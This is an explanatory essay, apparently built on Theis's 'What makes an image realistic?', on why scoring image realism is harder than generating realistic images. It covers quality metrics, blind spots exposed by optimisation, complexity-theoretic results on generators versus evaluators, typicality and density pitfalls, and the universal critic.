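# Why measuring realism is harder than generating realistic data

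## What a realism score is and which tasks need one

A realism score is a function that takes a piece of data, usually an image, and returns a number for how realistic it is. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) writes this function as U(x), where x is the data. U is low for realistic data and high for unrealistic data. Photo compression software could use such a score to avoid blur, and a laboratory could use it to decide which of two image generators is better. Theis argues that machine learning has no reliable realism score and no method for building one, even though image generators have improved enormously.

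The improvement in generators is easy to document. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025, which is close to chance. An expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said the old giveaways, such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, have largely disappeared. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, and its faster model can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds.

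Methods for scoring realism have not kept up with image generation. *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (2026), a study of colour in generated images, still reports a lack of reliable quantitative methods for assessing whether a generated image looks authentic. Researchers mostly rely on human ratings, which are costly and inconsistent. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* (2025) describes generated images as virtually indistinguishable from photographs and, in the same passage, calls the measurement of perceived realness underexplored.

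### Realistic compared with what?

A distribution is a rule for how often each possible outcome turns up. For a fair die, each of the six faces turns up a sixth of the time. Images have distributions too, with far more possible outcomes. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and almost every such list looks like television static. The photographs people take make up a tiny fraction of the possible lists, and some kinds turn up much more often than others. The rule for how often each one turns up is the data distribution, P. Nobody can write P down for photographs, but researchers have samples from it in large photo collections.

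Theis counts x as realistic if it is a plausible sample of P, meaning that it appears to have come about in the way P describes. Realism therefore depends on the choice of P. Theis gives the example of an image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which is realistic if P is the distribution of MNIST digits but unrealistic if P is the distribution of natural photographs.

The definition also separates realism from sharpness and prettiness. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, point out that real photographs are full of blur and noise. Backgrounds fall out of focus, moving objects smear, and dim scenes come out grainy. These flaws are realistic because cameras produce them in regular ways. Defocus depends on depth, and the main part of sensor noise grows with brightness at each point. So to make unrealistic examples for training their metric, Xu and colleagues blurred isolated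 regions without regard to depth and added equally strong noise everywhere. A photograph can fit P with a blurred background, but probably not with a single blurred sleeve on an otherwise sharp jacket.

An unrealistic image also comes from some process, such as a faulty generator or heavy JPEG compression, which leaves visible square blocks. Theis writes Q for the alternative distribution, meaning any process other than P that might have produced the data. An image's realism then depends on whether P or some Q explains it better.

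One complication of tying realism to P is that people miss some differences between generated and real data. Xu and colleagues show that generated images can look like photographs and still differ from them in their Fourier spectra, which record how much coarse and fine detail an image contains. Theis's definition describes an idealised observer who would catch such differences. The hope is that human judgement roughly agrees with this observer's, because people face a similar task. Theis's ideal score, the universal critic, is built for that observer, and *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) applies it in compression theory. Many products would need only a score that matches human judgement, which is a weaker requirement.

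The other complication concerns single images. If a generator outputs the same excellent portrait every time, a function that takes one image at a time will give every copy the same good score, but a person rating a stream of these images would soon notice the repetition. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, describe the opposite difficulty. Much of the theory defines realism as a match between two whole distributions, and under that definition it makes no sense to ask whether an individual image is realistic, which is what people ask. Theis lets x stand for one image, a small set of images or a video, so that the definition can also cover cases between a single image and a whole distribution.

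### Gradient descent and two kinds of generator

Image generators are neural networks: functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training a network means choosing the weights so as to lower a loss, a single number for how badly the network is doing. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. The computer moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, works out the gradient again, and repeats:

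w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. For example, a single weight with loss (w − 3)² starts at w = 0, with η = 0.1. The slope there is −6, so w moves to 0.6. The slope is now −4.8, so w moves to 1.08. Further steps move w towards 3, where the loss is zero.

Gradient descent can adjust an image as well as a network's weights. An engineer can freeze a network that computes U and repeatedly update the image's pixels, x ← x − η∇U(x), until further steps stop improving the score. Most of the difficulty with realism scores comes from this kind of use, because gradient descent optimizes the formula as written, whether or not it measures what its designers intended.

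A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D turns an image into a number, high for real images and low for generated ones (the opposite sign to U). In the version that Xu and colleagues use, D's loss is the average of D(G(z)) over generated images minus the average of D(x) over real ones, so D improves by pushing the two averages apart. G's loss is minus the average of D(G(z)), so G improves by making images that D scores highly. Training alternates between the two. The trained D is not a ready-made realism score, because it was trained to separate real images from the output of one particular generator. Theis notes that the best possible D changes whenever the generator does.

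Diffusion models now underlie the leading generators of images, audio and video, according to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026). Training begins by spoiling real images. Each step shrinks the image slightly towards grey and adds a little random noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

In this formula, x_{t−1} is the image before step t, ε is fresh noise, and β_t is a small number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise is added. After enough steps, no trace of the original remains. A network learns to reverse the process by estimating the noise in a noisy image. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the result as a gradual refinement of coarse structures into fine details. The procedure produces an image, but it does not produce a number for how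 realistic that image is.

### Metrics with and without an original

Researchers have many measures of image quality, which differ in the input they take. A full-reference metric compares an image with an original. The simplest, mean squared error, averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses this error on a logarithmic scale. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. A no-reference metric, such as U(x) applied to one image, takes the image alone.

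Full-reference metrics are easier to build but less widely useful, because a newly generated picture has no original to compare it with. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) got around this by copying a photograph in computer graphics, so that the photograph could serve as the original. It made the copy at three levels of realism and checked which metrics tracked the difference that people could see. The metrics included all four full-reference metrics above and a naturalness measure, which rates how close an image's brightness gradients are to those of natural photographs.

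Another family of scores compares sets of images. The best known is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. It uses Inception, a network trained to classify objects, to extract features from a set of real images and a set of generated ones. FID is the distance between the means and covariances of the two sets of features, and lower values are better. It doesn't require an original for each generated image, but it needs thousands of images to give a meaningful result, and that result describes the generator rather than individual images.

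Xu and colleagues give a reason to use FID with care. They computed FID between a reference set of real photographs and the output of a dozen generators, then between the reference set and a second set of real photographs. The second set scored 1.491 and a generator named RAR-XXL scored 1.482, so by this measure the generator's output was slightly closer to real photographs than other real photographs were. On the texture-based distance that Xu and colleagues propose instead, the photographs scored 0.105 and RAR-XXL scored 0.981. Their explanation is that a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore variation in fine texture, because details such as the texture of a dog's fur don't change what the object is. They also report that their distance agrees better than FID with human ratings of realness.

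### The tasks

Theis lists a wide range of applications for a realism score. In some, a person or a program reads the score and the image doesn't change. In others, the score is part of a loss, and gradient descent or another search method changes the image, or the network that generates it, to improve the score.

| Task | What the score is for | Only read, or also optimised? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Flagging items that do not fit the normal ones | Read |
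| Detection of synthetic images | Separating photographs from generator output | Read |
| Evaluation of generators | Ranking generators by their output | Read, unless developers tune a generator to the score |
| Distillation | Keeping a fast copy of a slow generator realistic | Optimised |
| Compression | Preventing blur and blocks in the decoded image | Optimised |
| Restoration and enhancement | Choosing plausible detail for a damaged or noisy photograph | Optimised |
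| 3D generation | Rating rendered views of a 3D object | Optimised |
| Reinforcement learning of image generators | Serving as the reward | Optimised |

In anomaly detection, P is whatever counts as normal, such as pictures of intact parts on a production line. A picture of a scratched part should then get a high U. Theis writes that the usual approach is to fit a model to normal examples and flag anything the model assigns a low probability.

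Detecting synthetic images has a slightly different aim from scoring their realism against photographs. A detector should flag even a flawless fake, because it did not come from a camera, whereas a realism score should rate that image as realistic. In practice, the images that are hardest to detect are also not always the ones rated highest for quality. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors, reports difficulty as AUC, the chance that a detector, given one real and one synthetic image, ranks the pair correctly, with 0.5 for guessing. Among the seven open-source generators in its hardest group, Kandinsky-5 was the most difficult to detect, with an AUC of 0.61, but three automated models of human preference ranked it only fourth for image quality. HiDream-I1-Full, which ranked first for quality, was comparatively easy to detect, at 0.83.

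FID and related metrics are mainly used to evaluate generators, by measuring the distance between two sets of images. A score for single images would also help distinguish good images from bad ones within a set, since the same generator can produce both from the same prompt.

In distillation, the score starts to shape the output. A diffusion model is slow because it runs its network many times for each picture. Distillation trains a second network to produce similar pictures in far fewer steps, and its loss needs a term that rises when those pictures stop looking real. Restoration removes noise, blur or damage from a photograph, and enhancement includes much of the processing a phone does after taking a picture. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy photograph, and a realism score would favour the plausible ones.

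In 3D generation, the score makes up for the shortage of 3D data. 3D models are expensive to collect but photographs are abundant, so developers render a 3D object from several angles and use a diffusion model trained on flat images to make each view more realistic. They then pass the corrections back from the rendered pixels to the object's shape and colours.

Reinforcement learning trains a generator by scoring its images with a reward model and shifting its weights towards images with higher rewards. A reward for realism is U with the sign reversed. *RealGen* (2025) takes its reward from detectors of synthetic images, on the reasoning that a more photorealistic image should be more likely to pass as real. Training then optimises a score that was designed for measurement, which risks reward hacking, where the reward rises but realism does not.

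### A loss with three terms

Compression is the task for which Theis writes the whole problem out. A decoder network g turns a short code z into an image x = g(z), and the aim is to find the z that makes this sum as small as possible:

R(z) + αd(x, x∗) + βU(x)

R(z) is the number of bits needed to store z, which is the file size. d(x, x∗) is the distance between the decoded image x and the original x∗, measured by a full-reference metric such as mean squared error. U(x) is the realism score. The weights α and β set how many bits a given gain in closeness or realism is worth.

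Without the U term, the result is blur. If a small file records that a patch is grass but not where each blade lies, a given pixel might be black (0) or white (255) with equal chance. A decoder that outputs black has an average squared error of about 32,500. Mid-grey (127.5) has half that error, although no pixel in the original is grey. Over a whole lawn, the output with the lowest average squared error is a smooth blur. Hamdi and Gündüz describe the same effect in JPEG images, which lose fine detail at low bit rates.

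Without d, the decoder's output need not resemble the original. Hamdi and Gündüz observe that a system can reach perfect realism with no bits by picking a good image at random from a fixed database. With all three terms, the decoder should draw realistic blades of grass roughly where the original had grass, even if no single blade matches.

The other optimised tasks fit the same pattern with small changes. Restoration has no file to shrink, so R drops out, and d compares x with the damaged photograph. In 3D generation, z describes the object, g renders it, and agreement with a text prompt replaces d. R and d are usually easy to compute, but nobody has a dependable formula for U.

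### Two claims about difficulty

Theis makes two separate claims about why that formula is missing. One is that scoring realism is harder than generating realistic data. Many people would expect the opposite, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. A network that generates convincing photographs must also encode, in some form, a great deal about what photographs are like, so one might expect that getting a score from it would take little extra work. A general method for turning any good generator into a dependable U would refute the claim.

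The other claim is that a score which withstands optimisation is harder to build than one which detects artefacts, the faults that real data would not show. A detector for blocks, blur and extra fingers has a limited list of faults to cover, and developers can measure its accuracy on a fixed collection of images. Once gradient descent runs against the detector, the possible faults are unlimited. In Theis's words, the function "has to anticipate any unrealistic examples an optimization might run into". The search can arrive at images that no camera, codec or generator has ever produced. Those images depend on U, so nobody can collect them for testing before U exists. High accuracy on a fixed benchmark is therefore good evidence that a score will work in tasks that only read it, but much weaker evidence that it will work in tasks that optimise it. The claim would be false if scores that did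 well on fixed images still ranked images correctly after a determined search for their weak points.

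## Theory: catching known faults versus withstanding a search for unknown ones

A detector's accuracy on a fixed collection of images is an average that weights each image equally. The images existed before anyone ran the detector on them.

An optimiser instead looks for the image x̂ with the lowest U(x) and passes on only that image. How well U rates other images then doesn't matter to the person who receives x̂. Theis notes that weaknesses in a score's design often show up only once someone starts optimising it.

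In computer science terms, a low error on a test collection is an average-case guarantee. A score under optimisation needs something closer to a worst-case guarantee, because a single badly wrong value can decide the output. This damage occurs only when U gives a very low value to an unrealistic image, called a blind spot of the score, because searching for low values leads directly to that image. If U instead gives a good photograph a high value, the search passes over it and finds another.

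### One bad image in a million

Suppose a perfect judge could give every image a number t for how unrealistic it is, scaled so that candidate images average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A developer builds a score U on the same scale that has a correlation of 0.9 with t. Its errors are normally distributed, except that one candidate in a million is a very unrealistic image (t = +5) that U rates as extremely realistic (−10).

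The developer tests U on 10,000 images. The chance that the test set contains at least one blind spot is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Even if it does, the measured correlation drops only from 0.90 to about 0.89. A test set would need about three million images for a 95% chance of including a blind spot, and somebody would still have to notice it.

Now suppose a search draws ten million candidates from the same source and keeps the one with the lowest U. On average, about ten of them will be blind spots, and the chance of drawing none is roughly 1 in 22,000. The lowest U among the ordinary candidates is about −5.3, so a blind spot at −10 is far lower. The search therefore returns an image about as bad as the worst few of the ten million ordinary candidates.

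The same search works well if the score has only ordinary noise. A candidate with score u then has an average true value of 0.9u, so the winner, at −5.3, has a true value of about −4.8. This is a little worse than its score because lucky noise helped it win, but the winner is still far more realistic than a typical candidate. Even a score that correlates with t at only 0.3 would give a winner with an average true value of −1.6. A mediocre score with only ordinary noise can therefore be a better target for optimisation than an excellent one with rare, extreme errors.

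| Candidates searched | Chance of meeting a blind spot | Average t of the winner, noise only | Average t of the winner, noise and blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | −4.8 | +5.0 |

When a score has blind spots, searching harder improves the results at first and then makes them worse. A product that shows its users the best of a hundred images would hit a blind spot about once in ten thousand uses, so its developers might reasonably call the score reliable. The same score would be useless to developers searching through millions of images.

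The two versions of the score differ in the size of their largest errors. Under the bell curve, an error as large as the one in the blind spot would be more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, which never happens in practice. The difference barely changes the correlation, because correlation weights each error by how often it occurs.

### Why gradients find blind spots faster

Gradient descent on the pixels searches much faster than drawing random candidates because pictures have so many dimensions. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608, and the gradient gives the slope of U in all of them. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a neural network, finds all these slopes with about as much computation as a few evaluations of U.

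A small step from an image in the direction of steepest descent lowers U by the step length times the length of the gradient. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes U by only 1/√196,608 of that amount, or 1/443, and raises it as often as it lowers it. The best of ten million random steps would lower U by only about 1.2% as much as the step in the direction of steepest descent.

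Tiny changes also add up. Suppose U changes by 0.001 whenever one of the 196,608 numbers moves by one brightness level out of 255. If every number moves one level in the direction that lowers U, then U falls by 197, as long as the slopes stay roughly constant over such a small step. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and U typically changes by a total of 0.44. The viewer sees the same picture in both cases, so a fall of 197 would have nothing to do with realism.

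The "one in a million" in the example is a frequency among images from a particular source, so a large enough test set from that source would contain the blind spot. But gradient descent over pixels can also reach images that the source would never produce, and no test set drawn from the source would contain those, however large.

Gradients only describe the neighbourhood of the current image, so gradient descent may never reach a blind spot if U is flat around it or rises on the way towards it. A score that returns only a yes or a no has no useful gradients, so the engineer has to go back to slower methods. Neural networks usually have useful gradients, because developers train them by gradient descent.

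None of this proves that every score has blind spots. A short program can check that every row, column and box of a completed sudoku grid contains the digits 1 to 9, and no search will find a wrong grid that passes. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for photographs, but that does not show that a good score is impossible. A search must also be able to reach a blind spot to exploit it. In compression, the term d(x, x∗) keeps the decoded image close to the original, which rules out distant blind spots but not nearby ones. It takes experiments to find out whether a particular score has reachable blind spots, and researchers have searched for them in many published quality metrics.

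### Retraining the critic

An obvious remedy is to add each new blind spot to the training data and train the score again. Adversarial training does this continually, and some developers train their reward models in the same way. The trouble is that the score then follows the current generator. For one common divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Theis gives the best possible critic as

T(x) = log q(x) − log p(x) + 1

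where q and p are the densities of the generator's output and of the real data. T is high for unrealistic images, like U.

Suppose a generator produces a certain kind of blurry image 100 times as often as it occurs among real photographs. With natural logarithms, T for such an image is about 5.6, so the critic penalises blur strongly. The generator learns to avoid blur and now produces these images at only a hundredth of their real frequency. The best critic then gives them −3.6, which rewards blur. This makes sense in training, because the generator has overcorrected. But the final critic therefore does not reliably penalise blur, and an engineer who froze it and optimised a new image against it could get a blurry result. Theis also blames the critic's dependence on q for the instability of adversarial training.

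### Is checking easier than producing?

That leaves the expectation that checking is easier than producing. Most people can recognise a good melody, but few can write one. Xiao observes in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* that people often explain the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science, in these terms. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the question is whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly. But problems in NP have a quick check by definition, and we lack one for whether a photograph is realistic.

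*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) makes the comparison more exact. It distinguishes two ways of representing a distribution: a generator, which takes random bits and returns a sample, and an evaluator, which takes a possible sample and returns its probability. The paper shows that even for very simple distributions, it can be hard to get one from the other.

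Their example uses coin flips and OR gates. Each coin counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and each output bit is 1 if at least one of up to three particular coins shows heads. Generating a sample is trivial because it only requires flipping the coins and reading off the output bits. To find the probability of a given string of output bits, an evaluator must in effect count all the coin patterns that produce it, which is difficult because the output bits share coins.

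A small example shows the difficulty. Take three main coins, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and one helper coin for each pair of them, with heads counted as 1. For each pair, the circuit outputs the helper and the OR of the helper and the two main coins. Suppose all three ORs are 1, the helpers for pairs 1–2 and 2–3 are 0, and the helper for pair 1–3 is 1. Because the helpers for pairs 1–2 and 2–3 are 0, at least one main coin in each of those pairs must be heads. Pair 1–3 adds no condition, because its helper already makes the OR equal to 1. Five of the eight patterns of the main coins meet both conditions. The helpers come out as required one time in eight, so the output has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64.

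An evaluator that returns 5/64 therefore also gives the number of solutions, five. With more coins, the same construction encodes any list of conditions of the form "at least one of these two". Counting the solutions to such a list is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Kearns and colleagues conclude that these distributions have no small evaluators unless small circuits can solve every problem in #P.

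A learner can nevertheless learn the generator from samples alone. An output bit wired to k coins is 0 only when all k show tails, which happens with probability 2^-k, so the learner can estimate k from the frequency of zeros. It can also work out how many coins several outputs share from how often those outputs are all 0 together. Kearns and colleagues use these estimates to reconstruct the wiring, and their learned generator matches the original distribution exactly.

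Kearns and colleagues give another example, "Hidden Coin", in which the learner can generate data after learning very little about it. The example uses squares modulo N, the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by N. Modulo 21, the squares that share no factor with 21 are 1, 4 and 16. Each sample is either a random square or a random square multiplied by a fixed non-square, and a biased coin decides which. The learner stores all its samples and makes a new one by picking a stored number and multiplying it by a fresh random square. If the stored number is the non-square 5 and the random square is 4, the result is 20, another non-square. The new samples therefore have about the right mix, although the learner never determines which are squares. An accurate evaluator would have to tell squares from non-squares, because they have different probabilities unless the coin is fair. Under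 the quadratic residuosity assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do this when N is the product of two large secret primes.

These examples disprove the general claim that a good generator must come with an evaluator. They have less bearing on realism scores, because a useful U only has to rank images sensibly, not return exact probabilities. No theorem of Kearns and colleagues rules out such a ranking for photographs.

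Evaluation can also be easier than generation. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes distributions for which a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but cannot feasibly produce a generator. Kearns and colleagues prove that some distributions are too hard to learn in either form, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert).

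The result that best supports the objection is Xiao's proof that if learning to appreciate is hard, then learning to create is hard too. Equivalently, a general method for learning to create would also yield a method for learning to appreciate. But "appreciate" here refers to PAC learning, the standard theory of learning to classify from labelled examples. That theory measures a classifier by its average error on new examples from the same source as the training data, much as researchers measure a detector. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier will withstand a deliberate search for its mistakes.

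### A generator that defeats every small critic

A critic can avoid the problem of evaluators because it only has to separate two sets of samples, without computing any probabilities. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, construct a small generator whose output is far from the real data even though no critic of practical size can detect the difference.

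Chen and colleagues measure "far" by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance samples of Q would have to move to become samples of P. It also equals the largest possible difference between a function's average value on P and its average value on Q, among functions whose slope is never steeper than 1. A critic is one such function. An exponentially large network could approximate all of them and would detect any difference. They consider critics of polynomial size, whose number of units grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. This includes any network a laboratory could hope to run on large inputs.

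In the simplest version, P is the distribution of completely random bit strings. The generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string, and each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. With a seed of 100 bits and an output of 200, it can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings. Nearly every random string differs from all of them in 20 or more places, so the generator's distribution is far from P. Yet any polynomial-size critic gives the generator's strings almost the same average value as random ones. As the strings get longer, the gap shrinks faster than one over any power of their length. Chen and colleagues extend the result to continuous data and to a broad family of target distributions. The main requirement is that the target is not concentrated around a few points, which they consider true of any reasonable distribution of images.

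The proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a seed in the way just described. Each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, and no polynomial-size circuit can tell the output from true randomness. Chen and colleagues also tried a well-known candidate generator. A neural network trained by standard methods failed to distinguish its output from random bits, although a better-trained critic might have succeeded.

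Under that assumption, even a perfect result against every practical critic does not guarantee that a generator has matched P. This is a milder problem for image quality than it may sound, because in the simple version P could also have produced every string the generator produces. The fault is in the strings the generator never produces, so a person looking at one output would see nothing wrong. The theorem also shows only that such generators exist, and ordinary training may never produce one.

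### The assumptions after October 2026

All these results rest on unproved assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly, and a prominent assumption of that kind failed in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

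2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The algorithm also counts solutions, and it works for conditions on any fixed number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation that counts solutions too.

The OR-gate result still stands, because Kearns and colleagues need only that polynomial-size circuits cannot do the counting, and the new running time is still far above polynomial. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, a problem with 2^64 variables would take 2^(0.75 × 2^64) steps, while an algorithm that took n³ steps for n variables would take 2^192.

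The new algorithm also applies to local pseudorandom generators. Each output bit is a condition on a few seed bits, so the algorithm can determine whether any seed produces a given string. For a truly random string, the answer is almost always no. This gives an attack on the generator, but the attack also takes more than polynomial time, so it does not contradict the assumption of Chen and colleagues, which concerns only polynomial-size circuits. That assumption would have failed if it had required security against attacks with nearly exponential running times. The assumption that one-way functions exist is also unaffected, because it too concerns only polynomial-time attacks.

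Quadratic residuosity faces a different threat. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Quadratic residuosity belongs to the older, number-theoretic family, and it fails if factoring large numbers becomes easy. If the weaknesses make factoring easy, Hidden Coin will no longer separate generators from evaluators. The OR-gate example still would, because it relies on the difficulty of counting instead of factoring.

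## Theory: why a good generator does not supply the score, and what an ideal score would be

The hardness results concern generators whose probabilities nobody can compute, but probability fails as a measure of realism even with a perfect model. Suppose a laboratory had a model of photographs that returned the exact probability P(x) of any image x. The obvious realism score would be U(x) = −log P(x), which is high for improbable images. Theis notes that this idea is widespread. Engineers use it in anomaly detection and have tried to make synthetic images more realistic by raising their probability.

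### The most probable sequence

Theis gives the example of a program that simulates a slightly biased coin. Suppose it prints 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 with probability 0.49, a thousand times. A normal run contains about 510 ones. But the most probable single sequence is a thousand ones, because 1 is the likelier result of every toss. That sequence is about 330 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 510 ones. Normal runs are still mixed because there are vastly more mixed sequences. −log P therefore gives the best score to a thousand ones, even though a programmer who saw that output would suspect a bug.

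One fix is to use the probability of a feature of the sequence, such as the number of ones. A count of 1,000 is extremely improbable, so this test finds the bug. It misses a program that prints 0101…01, whose count is normal. Adding tests for exact sequences doesn't solve the problem, because every sequence has a probability of roughly 2^-1000, so each test would reject its sequence with great confidence. A developer who kept adding them would eventually reject every sequence, including the normal ones.

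### Typical is not the same as realistic

The average of −log P(x) over samples of P is the entropy of P, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Information theorists call a sequence weakly typical if its −log P(x) is close to the entropy, and nearly all long sequences sampled from P are weakly typical. This suggests using the gap between −log P(x) and the entropy as a realism score. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), because trained models can give unfamiliar datasets higher likelihoods than their own training data.

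For the biased coin, the entropy of a thousand tosses is 999.7 bits, and the surprisal (−log₂ P) of a normal sequence is mostly within a bit or two of that. A thousand ones have a surprisal of 971.4 bits, so checking typicality reveals the bug that checking probability missed. But P depends only on how many ones a sequence contains, so 510 ones followed by 490 zeros match the entropy exactly and get a perfect score.

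The problem is worse with a fair coin. Every sequence of a thousand tosses has probability 2^-1000, so −log P(x) is always 1,000 bits, which is also the entropy. Every sequence therefore counts as typical, including a thousand heads in a row.

Theis's other example is a Gaussian distribution. If a picture's 196,608 numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the picture looks like static. Its density depends only on its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, which is within about 3 of 443 for practically every such picture. A picture in which every number equals 1 is blank, but its norm is also 443, so it gets a perfect typicality score. Theis points out that optimising an image for typicality under such a distribution would only adjust its contrast, without making neighbouring pixels independent as they are in static.

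Typicality works better in data compression, where a code only has to cover the sequences that are likely to occur. If the typical set doubles in size, the code needs one more bit per sequence, which hardly matters when each sequence already takes a thousand bits. But a realism score that accepts as many unrealistic sequences as realistic ones is useless. Typicality is also hard to define for complicated distributions. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concludes that nobody had yet successfully applied the idea to single items from a general distribution.

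### Densities depend on the units

A further problem with continuous data is that models return a density, meaning probability per unit of length or volume, which depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose the wait x between two buses follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one unit. Its density is e^-x, which is highest at zero, so the shortest waits look the most realistic. If we record y = e^-x instead, we keep the same information, but the density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so all waits look equally realistic.

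Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, for any ranking of the data points, there is a reversible change of coordinates that makes the densities follow that ranking. In some coordinates the density is the same everywhere, so every point passes the typicality test. They argue that a sound method with unlimited data should give the same result in any coordinates, because changing coordinates doesn't change the object in the picture.

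They also show the failure with ordinary pixel values. Nearly all the pixels in their artificial picture are close to black and about one in a thousand is white, so a viewer would call the white ones anomalies. But the blacks spread over a colour range with a thousand times the volume of the whites' range, so the two groups have the same density. Scoring pixels by density or typicality therefore misses the white ones and flags only a dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice among the blacks.

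### What a sampler leaves out

A generator nevertheless produces realistic data, so its procedure must contain something that P(x) lacks. Langevin dynamics is a simple method of drawing samples. It starts from any image and repeats the update

x ← x + ε∇log p(x) + √(2ε) · η

where p is the density of the real data, ε is a small step size and η is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the image towards higher density while the noise scatters it. With small steps, the images end up distributed almost exactly as P prescribes.

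For the static pictures, ∇log p(x) is −x. Each update therefore shrinks the contrast a little and adds a little noise, and the two balance when the standard deviation is about 1. Without the noise, the update is ordinary gradient descent on −log p(x), and the contrast keeps shrinking until the picture is uniformly grey, which is the most probable image.

The noise is therefore essential, but it is not part of any function of x, so an engineer cannot put it into the compression loss as U(x). The sampler also keeps moving from one plausible image to another for as long as it runs, whereas a loss function should give the optimiser a best image at which to stop.

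The same applies to diffusion models, whose noise estimates amount to gradients of the log-density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that developers prefer gradients because a density has to add up to 1 over all possible images, and the constant that ensures this is intractable to compute but disappears from the gradient. Adding up the gradients along a path between two images gives the difference between their log-densities. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) trains a network to return −log p(x) with the constant included. A good generator can therefore supply a density, but a density is a poor realism score.

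There is also a way to run the sampler without noise:

x ← x + ε(∇log p(x) − ∇log q_t(x))

Here q_t is the density of the images at step t. The update moves an image towards regions where real images are dense and away from regions where the current images are dense. If the static pictures start with too little contrast, the second term is larger and the contrast grows, and if they start with too much, the contrast shrinks. When q_t equals p, the terms cancel and the images stop moving. This looks much more like a loss function, but an engineer optimising a single image does not know q_t.

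### Comparing P with an alternative

Theis argues that probability and typicality measure the wrong thing. P(x) is the probability of the image assuming it came from P, but the user of a realism score wants to know whether it did. The answer depends on what else might have produced the image.

Divergences take this into account by comparing P with an alternative distribution Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

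D_KL[Q‖P] = average of log Q(x) − log P(x) over samples x of Q

If Q always prints ten zeros and P is ten tosses of a fair coin, then Q(x) = 1 and P(x) = 1/1,024 for that string, so the divergence is 10 bits. Another divergence, the total variation distance D_TV, runs from 0 to 1. An ideal observer who has to say whether a sample came from P or Q is right with probability ½ + ½D_TV. When D_TV is 0, the observer can only guess, and every sample of Q is perfectly realistic.

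The best critic for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, log q(x) − log p(x) + 1, depends on q, which is difficult to estimate when only one image is available. The simplest estimate, Q, puts all its probability on that image. Then log Q(x) is 0 and the critic becomes −log P(x) + 1, which is the failed probability score again. A Q that makes all images equally likely also gives −log P(x) plus a constant.

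Maximum mean discrepancy avoids estimating q by comparing the average features of two sets of images. But its ability to detect a difference can fall quickly as the number of dimensions grows, so it may need very many images. To score a single image, an engineer could compare features of its small patches with those of patches from many photographs. Theis objects that a realistic image need not be representative of all photographs. A picture of a clear sky, for example, has few of the textures that photographs contain on average.

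### A list of alternatives

The universal critic solves the problem of the unknown Q by considering many alternatives at once. Give each distribution Q_n a weight π_n, fixed before seeing the image, and include P itself in the list. The mixture is

S(x) = Σ π_n Q_n(x)

and the score is

U(x) = log S(x) − log P(x)

U is high when the alternatives together give x a much higher probability than P does. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test separates two fully specified hypotheses better than one based on the ratio of their probabilities. U is the logarithm of that ratio for S and P.

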